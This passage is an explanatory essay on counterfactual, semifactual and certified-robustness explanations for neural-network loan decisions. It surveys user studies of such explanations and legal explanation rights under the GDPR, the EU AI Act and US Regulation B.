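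The table also shows the weakness of causal recourse. If each £10,000 of extra income brings £3,000 of new debt but the causal model puts it at £2,000, the bank will recommend a raise that cannot work. The method also assumes that the model includes every relevant link and that everything else stays the same while the person acts. Banks rarely have good evidence for such equations. Kenny and Huang concede that a causal model is not always realistic and offer a version of their method that does not need one.

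For their own causal tests, they used models from earlier research. On the Adult census data, they measured how far a recommendation moved people from their original features. The average was 0.055 when they counted only the action and 0.063 when they included its consequences, so ignoring the consequences would have missed about an eighth of the total change. They checked robustness by sampling and with an adversarial attack. In 87% of cases the attack found no change of decision within the chosen radius, which is good evidence of robustness but not proof.

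A verifier could supply the proof if the equations are linear, because they can be added as an extra layer in front of the network. With £2,000 of new debt per £10,000 of income, the loan network approves the applicant at every income from £50,000 to £60,000, as long as the remainder stays within £500 of its present value. This certificate covers the side effects only if the equation is right. Even then, it doesn't show that the loan would benefit the applicant, because the equations link the features to one another and not to repayment.

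### What people learn from counterfactuals

Most counterfactual methods have never been tested with people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on the subject. Of these, 21% included user testing, and about 7% tested the specific property the method was meant to provide.

Their own experiment had 127 volunteers and a simulated app that classified people as over or under the alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach. In the training phase, participants guessed the app's answer for a series of people. After each guess, they saw the correct answer with some text. One group read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. Another read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit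 because he drank 5 units. A control group read only that John was over the limit. All three groups then predicted the app's answers for new people without any help.

Participants who read counterfactuals predicted more accurately than the control group, but no more accurately than those who read causal explanations. Yet they were more satisfied than the causal group with their explanations and trusted them more. The extra trust therefore did not reflect better understanding, at least as this test measured it.

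Participants also understood explanations about categories, such as gender or a full stomach, more easily than those about quantities, such as units or weight. This is a problem for certified explanations in lending, where income and debt are quantities and a radius adds another number to each.

*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports two further studies, which tested explanations of a model's confidence. In both, people who received counterfactuals predicted the model's behaviour better and trusted it more than people who received no explanation. Showing the counterfactuals as graphs instead of tables made no significant difference to understanding. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes the prediction test used in this kind of experiment, in which participants decide which of several cases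 will get the highest confidence score.

A certificate covers a whole region of inputs, and the closest user test of such explanations may be *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023), which studied counterfactuals that explain several similar cases together. The paper reports higher confidence, satisfaction and trust among participants who received these counterfactuals with a hint that the cases formed a group. But confidence did not differ significantly across the three conditions overall (p = 0.243), so the study is weak evidence that explaining a region helps people.

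These experiments measured what people could predict or how they felt, but none followed someone who had been refused a loan and was still trying to get one, which is the situation most counterfactual methods are supposed to address.

### Semifactuals, and the missing test of guarantees

The evidence on semifactuals is thinner. Kenny and Huang showed 15 people six loan decisions, three approvals and three refusals, each with a semifactual and a counterfactual. Participants rated how useful each explanation was from 1 to 5:

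| Decision | Semifactual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| approved | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| refused | 2.60 | 4.53 |

The differences are large and statistically significant despite the small sample. After an approval, people preferred to hear how much weaker their application could be and still succeed, for example that the bank would still lend to them with half the down-payment. After a refusal, they strongly preferred to hear what would have changed the decision. The researchers left "useful" undefined, and they acknowledge not having shown that semifactuals help people do anything better.

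They also argue that semifactuals about approvals are safe, because nobody can use them to persuade someone to accept a bad outcome. That seems too optimistic, because a borrower who halves the down-payment owes more, and the network's approval doesn't prove they can afford the larger debt.

None of these studies tested whether people benefit from a robustness guarantee. In 2023, Leofante and Lomuscio left its effect on trust to future user studies, and there seems to be no published test yet. Such a test should measure more than trust. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated blood-sugar app, in which people who saw rule-based explanations believed they understood the app better but were no better at predicting its advice, and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. The word "guaranteed" could easily have the same effect, especially if readers think it covers the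 real outcome. A more informative test would give some people a bare target and others a certified range, and count how many in each group choose a plan that the network would approve.

### Putting a radius into words

"Robust up to δ = 0.05" means nothing to most applicants, and "accurate to within 5%" is ambiguous. Five per cent of a £53,000 income is £2,650, but the certificate allows £5,000, because δ is a share of the whole £100,000 income scale. The bank should convert δ into pounds separately for each feature.

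Stating the result as "£53,000, give or take £5,000" might make an applicant with a job offer of £60,000 think they should turn it down. In the loan network, a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal at these debts. A verifier can prove that the network approves everyone with an income of at least £48,000 and a debt of at most £22,500. This rule covers more people than the box and is easier to state. It may also be easier to understand, because it replaces two quantities with two yes-or-no conditions, and people handle categories much better than quantities. It needs its own proof, though, because in another network a higher income could lead to a refusal.

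The new wording also uses up the safety margin. Someone who reads "at least £48,000" may aim for exactly that, and if they end up with £47,000 and a debt of £22,500, the network refuses them. It is therefore better to give both the target and the limits. The bank could write:

"We suggest aiming for an income of £53,000. If you earn at least £48,000 and owe no more than £22,500, and nothing else on your form has changed, our current scoring system will approve you. We may update the system before you apply again, and we also carry out other checks."

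The last sentence weakens the promise, but without it the applicant would believe something the bank hasn't proved. Retraining could undo the approval, and the certificate doesn't cover an identity check or a loan officer who can overrule the network.

### When "even if" discourages a challenge

Kenny and Huang warn that a semifactual after a refusal can make the person's situation seem hopeless. Experiments by McCloy and Byrne, which Aryal and Keane describe, offer some support for this. Participants blamed a choice less if the alternative would have led to the same result. A refused applicant who reads "even if you had earned £40,000, we would have refused" may likewise conclude that there is nothing to dispute.

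That conclusion can be wrong even though the semifactual is true and certified. Suppose the applicant owes £2,000, but a clerk typed £20,000. With the correct debt of 0.04, the score is 0.60 − 0.04 − 0.50 = 0.06, and the network approves the loan. The semifactual about income holds for the data on file, but it draws attention away from the incorrect debt figure. A counterfactual would be little better, since the applicant would conclude that they need to earn another £23,000.

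The same kind of proof can encourage a justified challenge if the bank words it differently. The refusal has a certified radius of 0.10, so it would stand if the true income were up to £10,000 higher and the true debt up to £5,000 lower. The bank could write: "We used an income of £30,000 and debts of £20,000. If you earned more than £40,000 or owed less than £15,000, please tell us, because the decision may change." The applicant would then know which data the bank used and how large an error would have to be before it could change the decision.

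This only helps with errors in the data. Someone may also object that the bank should not use a particular feature, or should give it less weight. A semifactual does not answer that objection, because it shows that the network applies its rule consistently, not that the rule is fair.

### What the law requires

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations while lawyers were arguing over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that it does, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer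 can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough to meet this requirement. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, but it does not require them or mention proofs. A counterfactual also leaves out part of what the Court requires. An applicant who is told "With an income of £53,000 we would have approved you" doesn't learn that the network used their debt as well.

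Certificates can still improve the answer when the loan applicant asks how far a different income would have changed the result, because a single altered input shows little about other incomes. With the debt held at £20,000, a verifier can prove that the network would have refused at every income up to £45,000 and approved at every income from £45,100 upwards. Together, the semifactual and the counterfactual give a nearly complete account of the role of income. Retraining does not affect this account, which concerns a decision the old network has already made.

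The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets to give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides. The applicant could therefore receive the plain statement while the authority or court receives the network and the certificate.

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can demand one when an organisation makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it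 will probably matter most for decisions that the GDPR right does not cover because a bank employee made them with the network's help. A certified counterfactual describes how the network would have behaved, but not how much weight the employee gave to its score.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, has a general start date of 2 August 2026 and no exception for Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify the relevant systems until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. For private companies, the amended Act will apply to high-risk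 systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps its old system might therefore avoid the duty to explain for longer.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR should also guide Article 86. BEUC says an explanation must enable people to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it, for instance if the system learned from biased data or nobody supervised it properly. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. A certificate for one applicant's case contains almost none of the information BEUC wants, because it describes the finished network, not how the bank built or supervised it.

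In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Telling them that their score was too low is not enough. The loan applicant's notice might list insufficient income and excessive debts in relation to income. Unlike a counterfactual, it would not have to include an income that would have been enough. But a counterfactual that changes only income cannot replace the notice. Debt was also a reason for the refusal, since the network would have approved the loan with the same £30,000 income and a debt of £2,500.
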